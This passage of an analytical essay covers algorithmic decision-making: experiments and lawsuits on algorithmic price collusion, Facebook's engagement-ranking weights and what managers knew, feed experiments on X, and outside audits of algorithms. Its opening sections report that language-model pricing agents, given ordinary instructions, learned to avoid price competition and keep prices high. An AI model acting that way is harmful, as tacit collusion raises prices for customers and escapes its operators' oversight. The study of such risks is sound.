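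In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results held with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and when the competing firms used different pricing agents. This partly answers *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), which points out that most experiments pit identical or nearly identical agents against each other in very simple markets, and argues that collusion is less robust when agents differ. That paper also notes that there is no large-scale public data yet because firms began using language models for pricing only recently. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the early users.

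Other experiments have found different kinds of harm. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that sold several products divided the market between them instead of competing across all of it. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) simulated sellers whose production costs fell, and in one of its main scenarios they passed on only part of the saving. The paper notes that this does not prove collusion.

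These experiments show that ordinary instructions can lead capable models to avoid price competition. They are much weaker evidence about prices in shops, where there are more sellers, costs change and customers can delay a purchase. A sensible human manager with one competitor would also worry about a price war.

### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence from a real market. German petrol stations must report every price change to the authorities, which gave the researchers detailed data. They did not know which stations used pricing software, so they looked for sudden, lasting shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how fast it responded to rivals. They classified a station as an adopter if several of these measures shifted at about the same time. Many stations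 met this test in 2017, when the software became widely available.

An earlier version of the paper, from 2020, found that margins rose by about 9% on average at adopting stations with local competitors and did not rise at those without any. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, but rose by about 28% if both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would be a little over 2 cents. The increase appeared only about a year after both stations had adopted, which fits with the programs learning to respond to each other.

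If the software had only helped stations predict demand, stations without competitors should have benefited too. It is therefore hard to explain why both stations had to adopt it without some effect on competition. But the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour and never saw the software. They could not rule out that neighbouring stations had bought it from the same supplier, which would make the situation closer to the RealPage case than to one with two independent programs.

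Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that some online retailers updated prices far more often than others, and showed in a model that this difference in speed can raise prices without collusion. Suppose one hardware chain changes its prices every Monday, while another uses a program that undercuts it by 2% within the hour. If the slower chain cuts the price of its drill from $110 to $100, the faster one drops to $98. The slower chain gains an hour of extra sales but gives up $10 a drill for the rest of the week. It does better to keep its price high, and the faster chain can then charge nearly as much. Neither chain is punishing the other or giving up a profitable sale.

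This mechanism does not fit the German results well, at least in its simplest form. It predicts higher prices when one station is fast and the other slow, but margins in two-station areas rose only when both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. The mechanism is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to ban algorithmic collusion, because a ban would not stop it from raising prices.

Pricing software can also make markets more competitive. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, summarises theoretical models in which cartel members with better forecasts are more tempted to undercut the others when they expect high demand.

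### Gibson v. Cendyn

The American lawsuits so far mostly concern firms that used the same program. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip sued several hotel operators and Cendyn, which supplied the operators with software called GuestRev. GuestRev recommended room prices at least once a day, and a hotel could set it to "autopilot" to apply the prices automatically. According to the opinion, reprinted in FindLaw's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, the guests alleged that Cendyn advertised a 90% acceptance rate for its recommendations.

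The guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its prices. The trial court found no facts to support this, and the guests dropped the claim on appeal. They still argued that the hotels' separate licences, taken together, had raised prices. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that argument in August 2025.

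The court compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from the same firm that guests like to sleep late, all of them may start charging for a late check-out, but they still compete for guests. A licence for pricing software likewise did not limit what a hotel could charge. The court added that firms may lawfully watch their competitors and make the same choices, and that higher prices alone are not evidence of an illegal restraint.

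The comparison works less well if the software changes how hotels expect each other to react. A hotel might be able to predict whether its neighbour will match a discount if it knows they use the same program, but not from knowing that guests like to sleep late. However, the guests had not alleged an agreement to take advantage of this, and section 1 required one.

The ruling leaves room for liability on different facts. The court said its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential data, as RealPage allegedly did with landlords' data. It also said hotels that had agreed to follow the recommendations would not escape liability merely because they could refuse them. And it did not decide whether a firm restrains trade when it gives an outside supplier binding power over its prices. A firm that leaves auto-accept on comes close to giving its supplier that power, so a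 later case on this point could matter more for delegated decisions than *Gibson*.

The Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case in December 2025, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*, and the Supreme Court declined to take it in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). The ruling therefore stands, but it binds only the federal courts in the Ninth Circuit. The federal antitrust agencies had taken a stricter view. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), they argued that competitors can break the law by using a common algorithm for their starting prices, even if their final prices differ. The agencies also argued that hiring the same supplier can count as accepting an invitation to act together.

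### Two courts and one program

Yardi, a competitor of RealPage, sells rent-setting software called Revenue IQ. Tenants sued Yardi in California state court and in federal court in Seattle, and the two cases have developed differently.

In California, both sides agreed to begin with the question of whether the software used one landlord's data to recommend rents to another. Yardi handed over its source code. The order attached to the Alameda County Superior Court's *Final Judgment* (2025) found that the program could not use landlords' confidential data in this way. A landlord could choose three to five comparable buildings for the program to consider, but Yardi got the rents for these comparisons from agents who telephoned landlords and posed as prospective tenants. The judge, Michael Markman, thought this was the opposite of a scheme in which landlords volunteered their data in return for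 competitors' data. The tenants then argued that the landlords had accepted an invitation to use a common program. Markman ruled that they had no evidence of an agreement between landlords, and gave judgment for Yardi without a trial.

Examining the source code settled the question of data sharing far better than witnesses could have, but it could not show whether rents were too high. The programs of Calvano and colleagues would also have passed this examination easily, because they used only prices that every firm could see.

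According to A&O Shearman's *Washington District Court Denies Motion To Dismiss In Algorithmic Rent Price-Fixing Case* (2024), Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle refused to dismiss the tenants' case in December 2024, holding that collusion through an algorithm could be ordinary price-fixing and illegal per se. Law360's *Duffy v. Yardi Systems Inc et al* records that one landlord, FPI Management, agreed in September 2025 to settle for $2.8 million, and that Lasnik dismissed the claims against out-of-state landlords in March 2026 because his court had no jurisdiction over them.

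Yardi again relied on its source code when it asked for judgment without a trial. Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit* reports that in October 2026 Lasnik largely refused and let the tenants seek evidence from the landlords. The two rulings don't necessarily conflict, because the code shows what the program does with data, but an agreement between landlords would appear in their e-mails and meetings.

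### New laws in California and New York

California's Assembly Bill 325 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to a "common pricing algorithm", meaning any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing another business into adopting the prices the algorithm recommends. It also makes it easier to sue under California's antitrust law, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

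AB 325 would probably not have changed the result in the California Yardi case, which failed for lack of evidence, not because of how the tenants worded their complaint. The law also does not cover two firms whose separate programs learn to keep prices high. If both firms used the same general-purpose language model, the model might count as a common pricing algorithm, but a plaintiff would still need to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

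New York's law, which took effect on 15 December 2025, covers only residential rents but goes further. It applies to software that collects rents or other lease information from several landlords, analyses the data and recommends rents or occupancy levels. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on those recommendations breaks the law even without an agreement with another landlord. The law does not distinguish between public and confidential data, so it might cover the telephone surveys that the California court found unobjectionable. RealPage sued in November 2025 to have the law struck down, arguing that it restricts free speech.

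Several cities have passed similar rules. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) describes a wave of suits under municipal rules, which it says may offer a simpler path to liability than antitrust law. Proving that a landlord used a program is generally easier than proving an understanding among landlords.

The litigation is spreading beyond housing. In June 2026, drivers in California accused Marathon, BP, 7-Eleven and other fuel retailers of handing confidential data and pricing decisions to a software company, according to Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices*. If the drivers prove that the retailers gave up those decisions, a court may have to answer the question about binding delegation that *Gibson* left open.

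### What a compliance officer could detect

A company's compliance officer can find most of the evidence that matters under current law. She can read the contract with the software supplier, ask which data the program uses and where they come from, and search emails for contact with competitors. She can also find out whether the supplier promises that competitors will follow the same recommendations. If the company uses a language model, she can read its instructions and the reasoning it outputs.

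It is much harder to tell whether the resulting price is above the competitive level. She would need to estimate competitors' costs and how customers would respond to other prices. Calder-Wang and Kim needed fifteen years of data to do this for rents. The program's log might show that it cut its price from $1.78 to $1.54 after a competitor's discount and raised it again over the next few rounds. That could be punishment, but it would look like an ordinary response to a sale.

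A language model's note to "avoid a price war" does not by itself prove an unlawful agreement, because a human manager may lawfully think the same thing. Such a note would still alarm a lawyer, and the experiment by Fish and colleagues suggests that this kind of reasoning can raise prices.

Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's criminal antitrust enforcement, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He argued that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. This gives a company a reason to check for shared data and contacts with competitors, but much less reason to look for tacit collusion, because it would discover only that it was earning more money without breaking section 1. The board's duty of oversight does not provide that reason either, since it mainly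 concerns breaches of law.

A cautious company could tell its program to ignore competitors' prices or to favour sales volume. If its competitors did not do the same, it would bear the cost alone.

### Testing the software

A program, unlike a person, can repeat a past decision under slightly different conditions. Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators and courts could demand suspect programs and run them in a simulation of the industry. They could then force one program to cut its price, as in the experiment, and see whether the others respond with a temporary price war that makes the cut unprofitable. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, proposes making it illegal in itself to use certain kinds of pricing algorithm that support supracompetitive prices. A firm would then be liable for what its program does, whether or not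 it had agreed anything with a competitor.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that uses a firm's own records and does not require its code. The regulator checks whether the firm could have earned more by consistently charging different prices, given its competitors' prices at the time. A program fails if it charges $1.78 every round when $1.58 would have earned 10% more. A program that charges the competitive price of $1.47 passes, because no other price would have earned more.

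This test takes fewer resources, but a program could also fail it just because it learned badly. The test would also hold software to a stricter standard than people, since human managers may lawfully decide against a price cut because they expect a competitor to match it. The stricter standard may be justified if software is better than people at keeping prices high, but Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct comparison of the two.

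Neither test would catch every program that keeps prices high. A program that always undercuts its competitor by 2% does not punish anyone, so it can pass while prices stay high for the reason Brown and MacKay describe. Costs and demand also change in a real market, so a sharp price cut may be a response to cheaper supplies rather than a punishment.

The forced price cut has another practical problem, because what a program learns depends on which programs it learned against. A regulator that tested one firm's program against a substitute for its rival's might see nearly competitive prices, as Calvano and colleagues did at first when they paired programs that had not learned together. The regulator would need the programs of all the main competitors as they were at the time of the suspected collusion, including what they had learned. Firms that use a language model from an outside supplier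 may be unable to provide this, because the supplier could have replaced the model since. They would also have to keep the exact instructions they gave the model, because Fish and colleagues found that a single sentence about long-run profit was enough to change prices.

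## What Facebook's managers knew about its ranking system

Staff at Facebook, now part of Meta, set a few numbers that influence what billions of people see on the site. Facebook's researchers studied the effects of those numbers for years, and in 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked many of their memos. Outsiders can therefore compare what people at the company knew about the algorithm with what managers did about it.

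### How a feed puts posts in order

A large social network has far more posts than anyone can read, so software first picks a few hundred candidates for each user and then sorts them. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains the sorting in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

1. For each post, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it or react in some other way. It relies mainly on how similar users reacted to similar posts.
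2. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that staff have set for that kind of reaction.
3. It adds up the results to get a score, which Facebook also adjusts for how close the user is to the person who posted.
4. It shows the posts with the highest scores first, with some changes for variety.

Twitter, now X, later published a formula of the same kind, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

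Suppose the software has to order two posts for one user, a friend's holiday photo and a politician's attack on a rival.

| | Friend's photo | Politician's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 40% | 5% |
| Probability of an emoji reaction | 10% ("love") | 10% ("angry") |
| Probability of a comment | 2% | 6% |
| Score if each counts as 1 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Score if they count as 1, 5 and 30 | 1.50 | 2.35 |

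With equal weights, the photo comes first. With weights of 1, 5 and 30, the attack scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 5 + 0.06 × 30 = 2.35 and moves to the top, although neither the user nor the posts have changed. The order of each feed is a delegated decision, since no employee sees it before the user does, but people choose the weights. They thereby set the ranking objective, the measured quantity that the software is built to increase.

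### Meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour interaction between friends and family over professional videos and articles. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported from the leaked documents that staff also had a commercial reason, because comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and they feared that users might eventually leave.

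Facebook called the new ranking objective "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then raised or lowered the points depending on whether friends or strangers were interacting. The company had surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful, according to the television station KEYT. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, which fits the multipliers better than the thirtyfold gap between a like and a substantial comment.

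*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article, reported that emoji reactions had counted as five likes since 2017, though Facebook told the news site Mashable that year that they counted only "a little more". Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticized the article for dwelling on anger when all five new emojis had the same weight. The criticism is fair, because nothing in the documents suggests that Facebook set out to promote anger. They suggest only that it chose a measure on which angry posts happened to do well.

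The change succeeded by the company's own standards. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day.

### What the researchers found

In surveys that summer, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, e-mailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest and that his staff felt pressure to produce more of them. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's data scientists took up his complaint, writing that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. They largely blamed the weight the ranking system gave to reshares, among which they found misinformation and violent content "inordinately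 prevalent".

In April 2019 two researchers reported what European political parties had told Facebook. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking formula had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. If these accounts are right, the formula affected what politicians wrote as well as what users saw. But the accounts come from the parties themselves, and a party that runs a negative campaign has a reason to blame Facebook.

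The evidence on anger was more systematic. Data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, low-quality news and posts against vaccines. Managers could have read similar findings in an outside report published that year, which found that divisive topics were rising and the angry emoji dominated many pages (Nieman Lab, 2021).

### Which fixes survived

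Staff proposed remedies before and after the 2018 change. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes one called Sparing Sharing, which Carlos Gomez Uribe's team developed after he joined the company in 2017. Uribe wanted to reduce the influence of the most active accounts, which were unusually partisan. Someone who interacted with 1,500 posts had far more influence on the ranking than someone who interacted with 15.

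Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, objected that a proposed change to the ranking system would be unfair to enthusiastic users. People who heard him said he gave the example of a Girl Scout troop promoting its cookies. Kaplan did not remember the example but said he had worried about publishers with keen followers. The dispute went to Zuckerberg, who approved the change at a fifth of its proposed strength and, according to people briefed on the meeting, asked staff not to bring him something like that again.

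By then any significant proposal of this kind needed approval from the policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments as well as from engineers. Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up this approval process, said it addressed a reasonable concern that engineers might let their politics influence the platform. Negative reviews from the policy team ended an attempt to build a system for identifying highly polarising content. Kaplan called some efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic". He and others also worried that some changes would affect conservative users most, when Republicans were already accusing Facebook of bias. Uribe accepted that his proposal would have had that effect in the United States but said the opposite was true in other countries.

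Another proposal concerned chains of reshares. The 2018 formula boosted posts that people further down a chain were likely to share or comment on. Early tests showed that cutting this boost for political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. That April Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other content. She told colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing this, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", MSI being the measure that had caused the problem.

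Facebook took longer to change the weight of the angry emoji. It cut all emoji reactions from five points to four in 2018. In July 2019 staff began circulating a proposal to count the angry one as a single like or as nothing, but the company dropped a worldwide version at the last minute. An employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out" because managers did not want to treat some emotions differently from others. Facebook cut the angry emoji's weight to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and, despite earlier fears, were as active as before.

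Setting the weight of anger to zero was only a limited fix. In the example of the two posts, it lowers the politician's score from 2.35 to 1.85, which still beats the photo's 1.50 because of the comments. Narayanan points out that Facebook also cut the weight of reshares from 30 to 1.5 in 2020 but kept the weight of comments high. He suspects that this helped posts designed to start arguments, though he had no later documents to check this against.

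Facebook sometimes faced a trade-off between limiting harmful posts and keeping people on the app. It trained a model on users' opinions of which posts were "bad for the world" and used it to rank such posts lower in the feed. The first version worked, but people opened the app less often, so the company replaced it with a weaker one.

### Meta's reply

In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), Facebook's vice-president of global affairs, called it "just plain false" that the company systematically ignored inconvenient research, and accused the newspaper of quoting selectively. He wrote that some ideas have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, and that a company that did no such research would be more worrying. Another executive, Lars Backstrom, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, which is why Facebook employed a team to track them down.

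Clegg is right that no company can adopt every proposal, and leaked memos may leave out good arguments that managers made in conversation. The fixes Facebook adopted show that it did not ignore all its research. But Clegg was replying to a whole series of articles and did not discuss the ranking formula or the April 2020 meeting. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Backstrom explained that the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed their benefits for such topics. Facebook's data scientists had been making much the same case since 2018.

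### The emergency changes of 2020

Around the US presidential election of November 2020, Facebook made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its feed to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used data supplied by Meta and found that untrustworthy sources' share of all news views fell by about 24% between election day and early March 2021. Facebook then returned to its previous practice, according to University College Dublin, where the paper's senior author works.

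After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook capped the ranking weight of live video at 60. The weight had been as high as 600 because the company wanted more people to broadcast.

The public does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did, so Bagchi and colleagues can only call them the likely cause of the fall. Investigators from the congressional committee on the attack wrote in Just Security's *Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation* that many of the changes worked well before the election, but that conspiracy theories about the result then spread through groups. Still, managers had prepared changes to the feed, applied them within weeks and withdrew them afterwards, which makes it hard to argue that they could not alter it.

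Facebook may have had good reasons to withdraw the rules, since rules that suit a disputed election can bury legitimate news in an ordinary month. But some employees, cited by Bagchi and colleagues, said the company withdrew them because it wanted to grow.

### Losing control and declining to use it

A company can fail to control its software because nobody there can change it, or because the people who can change it decide not to. In the first case, the company needs better tools, such as the hard blocks and kill switches used in automated trading. Those tools don't help when managers prefer the results they are getting.

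In one clear case, Facebook lost control of its ranking system. It often suppressed a harmful post by halving its score, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a small number reached a billion and could still rank at the top after their scores were halved. Staff wrongly believed they were suppressing these posts, much as Knight Capital had a $2 million limit that could not block an order.

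Facebook's managers understood the larger decisions they made about the ranking system. Facebook was already using a change from Stepanov's team for some topics, and Zuckerberg understood it well enough to say when he would refuse it.

Narayanan disputes that engineers have much control. They can adjust a few weights, but publishers and users then adapt in ways nobody foresees, and he thinks the 2018 and 2020 changes may both have backfired for this reason. He is persuasive that effects are hard to predict, but a company doesn't need to predict them if it can test a change on some users, measure the result and reverse it, as Facebook routinely did. Narayanan also raises a harder problem: such tests miss effects on society. If a formula makes Polish politics nastier, it does so for users in both the test group and the control group. Facebook's managers had been warned about such effects but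 had not measured them.

Facebook's managers mainly lacked one of the four conditions for control, a reason to act. The chief executive had the knowledge by April 2020 at the latest, and he had the power to change the weights. Action came late because managers turned proposals down, not because reports were slow. Nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion in revenue in 2020 came from advertising, and the company treated engagement as a sign of the health of the business. The researchers had the knowledge and a reason to act, but they could not launch a change without approval.

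Newspaper editors may also print quarrels because they sell, so this motive existed before ranking algorithms. Delegation probably made it easier for Facebook's managers to act on it, because they chose a formula that applied to everything and didn't have to choose each divisive story as an editor does. Narayanan describes a belief among engineers that deferring to the data in this way kept them neutral.

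### What Zuckerberg's votes leave to the board

In most companies, directors can overrule or dismiss a chief executive who takes a risk they think is wrong. Meta's directors can't do so in any lasting way, because Zuckerberg holds most of the votes and can replace directors who oppose him. He owns a much smaller part of the stock, but most of his shares carry ten votes each, while the publicly traded ones carry one.

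The board can still demand reports, question researchers, hire outside experts and send conflicts of interest to a committee of independent directors. A director can resign and say why. These powers would help the board learn what Zuckerberg knows, but they give it little power to make him act on it. The newspaper investigations do not mention anyone briefing the board on the ranking research, so the directors may not have known about it either.

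Fiduciary duty does little to constrain the company here, since the 2018 formula seems to have served both Facebook and its shareholders. Ranking quarrels highly is generally lawful, so it would count as a business risk, which falls largely outside the duty of oversight. The derivative suit that Meta's directors settled was different because it concerned alleged privacy violations.

Zuckerberg's voting control meant that nobody could overrule him in 2020, but it doesn't explain why he decided as he did. A board with full power might have made the same choice, because ordinary shareholders also profit from engagement. A founder who can't be outvoted is freer than a hired manager to give up some engagement, as Zuckerberg did in January 2018 when he accepted that people would spend less time on the site.

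### Experiments on Facebook and Instagram

How much the refusals mattered depends on what the ranking did to users. In 2023 academics working with Meta published several experiments from the 2020 election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first, from late September to late December. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists a fall in polarisation among the researchers' predictions. Users given this feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

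*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. The researchers cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources to 36% for some users, against 54% in the control group. None of eight measures of attitudes changed, including *affective polarisation*, which is hostility towards the other party. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

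A third experiment removed reshared posts, which Facebook's data scientists had blamed for much of the harm. This did not change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* Meta could not veto publication of Nyhan and colleagues' results, and the academics had the final say over the analysis.

Bagchi and colleagues object that Facebook introduced the break-glass changes in the middle of the experiments. Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological feed with a version of the normal feed that had unusually little untrustworthy content. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the normal feed. The emergency changes may account for a considerable part of that gap, although the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and their periods only partly overlap.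 The objection's effect on the finding about attitudes is less clear, because nobody tested whether the ordinary feed polarised people more than the emergency version did.

### Experiments on X

Later experiments did not need a platform's cooperation. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking selected with those in a chronological feed. The selected tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They also made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other party, though this was a response to particular tweets and may not last.

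*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) looked for a longer effect. In the summer of 2024, the researchers recruited 1,256 X users, who installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved such posts down for some users and added more of them for others.

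Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate these shifts with about three years of change in American society. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could be as low as 0.15 degrees. Participants did not use X significantly less when hostile posts were ranked lower. Facebook's managers would have wanted a larger test, because a drop in activity too small to detect among 1,256 people could still matter to a company with billions of users.

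Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment for judging the earlier results, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, randomly assigned. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index of policy and current events. They were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Users who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not change their views.

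This may be because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. If so, experiments that remove an algorithm after years of use, such as the 2020 study of chronological feeds, will miss much of what it did. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and they may not be typical because they had chosen it over the default. Switching feeds in either direction did not change affective polarisation or party loyalty, so the result does not show that the algorithm made people more hostile.

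None of these experiments could test the most serious warning from Facebook's researchers, that the formula had changed what political parties wrote, because participants in every group saw posts from parties and publishers that had already adapted to it. There is good evidence that ranking by engagement makes anger more prominent, and moderate evidence that reordering a feed can shift some attitudes slightly. The evidence does not support blaming Facebook for America's political divisions, which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, as a company spokesman pointed out.

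### Teenagers and the trials of 2026

In 2026 the argument over what Meta knew turned to teenagers and reached the courts. At a trial in Los Angeles, where a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, Zuckerberg asked why people would "keep using the product" if they were not having a good experience. Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta's back-to-back courtroom losses*, took the remark as a sign that the company was out of touch. The remark also conflicts with Facebook's own research from the summer of 2018, when daily use held up in tests of the new formula even though many users said in the company's surveys that their feeds had got worse.

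State attorneys general accused Meta of misleading families about "the existence and severity" of the risks to children (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). Arturo Béjar, who had led work on child safety at the company, testified at their trial in August. Meta denied the allegations and settled within days, so the jury never decided what the company had known.

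*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the terms include an option for teenagers to switch to a chronological feed without personalised ranking. Meta had already run chronological feeds in 2020 for an experiment by Guess and colleagues, so it could have offered teenagers this choice years before a lawsuit gave it a reason to.

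## Audits by outsiders

Facebook's researchers knew a lot about the ranking system but could not change it or publish what they found. A regulator can require a company to open its systems to an outsider who reports to someone other than the chief executive. American regulators had required this of Facebook since 2012, but only for privacy, not for ranking. In 2017, after Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of 87 million users, the outsiders reported that Facebook's privacy controls worked.

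### What an audit consists of

An audit has five parts: the *criteria*, the auditor's *access* to what they need to see and test, the auditor's *independence*, the *opinion* they report and the *consequence* of an unfavorable one. Independence means the firm cannot reward or punish the auditor for the result.

An accountant who audits the hardware chain works from published accounting rules. To check the value of its stock, she counts the drills in the warehouse and compares them with the invoices. Someone who audits the chain's pricing program has no such rules. She could test whether the program ever sells below cost, whether it uses competitors' confidential data, or whether it charges more in poor neighbourhoods, and the program might pass two of these tests and fail the third.

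| Part | Financial audit of a listed company | Audit of an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published accounting standards | Written for one law or settlement, or by the firm itself |
| Access | Ledgers, contracts, confirmations from banks | Code, data, logs and staff, or only what any user can see |
| Independence | Licensed auditors under a regulator's supervision, paid by the client | Usually no licence, and usually paid by the client |
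| Opinion | Standard wording, published with the accounts | No standard wording, often secret or heavily redacted |
| Consequence | Investors and lenders may withdraw their money | Depends on a regulator or on bad publicity |

Farley and Lansang (2025) argue that an AI audit has to examine the input data, the structure of the model, how the developer trained it and how the firm uses it. They want to know whether the system is worse than the people it would replace, but few audits of people's decisions exist for comparison.

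A monitor, such as the one who will oversee RealPage's compliance, checks over several years whether a firm obeys a particular order. A firm's assessment of itself, like those that trading firms prepare, is not independent, even if it is honest. Job titles don't reliably show which kind of review someone does. The person who will check Meta's treatment of teenagers is called an "auditor" but does a monitor's job, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) calls the professionals who examine Facebook's privacy programme "assessors".

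### Facebook's assessments under the 2012 order

The FTC's 2012 order required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and to have an independent professional assess it every two years. FTC officials called these assessments audits and expected a lot from them. *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) quotes the agency's then head of consumer protection as saying that auditors would make sure companies kept the promises in their privacy policies. Another official predicted that an audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

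Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy controls. PwC's report on the years 2015 to 2017 found that the controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to the privacy group EPIC (2018), which obtained a redacted copy.

The Star's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018) places Cambridge Analytica's access within the period PwC assessed, while the Daily Herald reports only that Cambridge Analytica may have tapped the data then. Either way, PwC's conclusion that Facebook's controls were effective looks wrong. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook kept sharing data about app users' friends with outside developers until at least June 2018, and that it generally did not screen developers before giving them access. If that is true, the practice that made the misuse possible continued throughout the period PwC assessed.

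Gray explains how a professional firm could reach such a conclusion. Facebook and Google both chose a kind of audit called an *attestation*, in which management asserts that its privacy programme has certain features and the assessor looks for evidence that they exist. According to PwC's report, Facebook's management had developed the criteria. Google's criteria had seven points, including a written programme, staff to work on it and a process for assessing risks. The assessor confirmed, for example, that some employees had received privacy training. Gray faults the assessments for not mapping where users' data went or identifying what the companies had promised users.

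A security specialist she quotes compares this to an athlete who designs the high-jump bar and then clears it. Another uses the example of passwords, where an assessment checks whether company policy requires strong ones, while an audit tests whether someone can set up an account with a weak one. An assessment in effect lets companies set the terms on which assessors judge them. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, from an association of privacy professionals, notes that PwC appeared to concede that the distinction is important.

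Gray worked from heavily redacted public copies and could not see the contracts between the assessors and the companies, so she could not be sure which professional standards applied. After working at the FTC, she had joined DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google. But her main point is based on the wording of the published opinions, which refer to criteria that management supplied.

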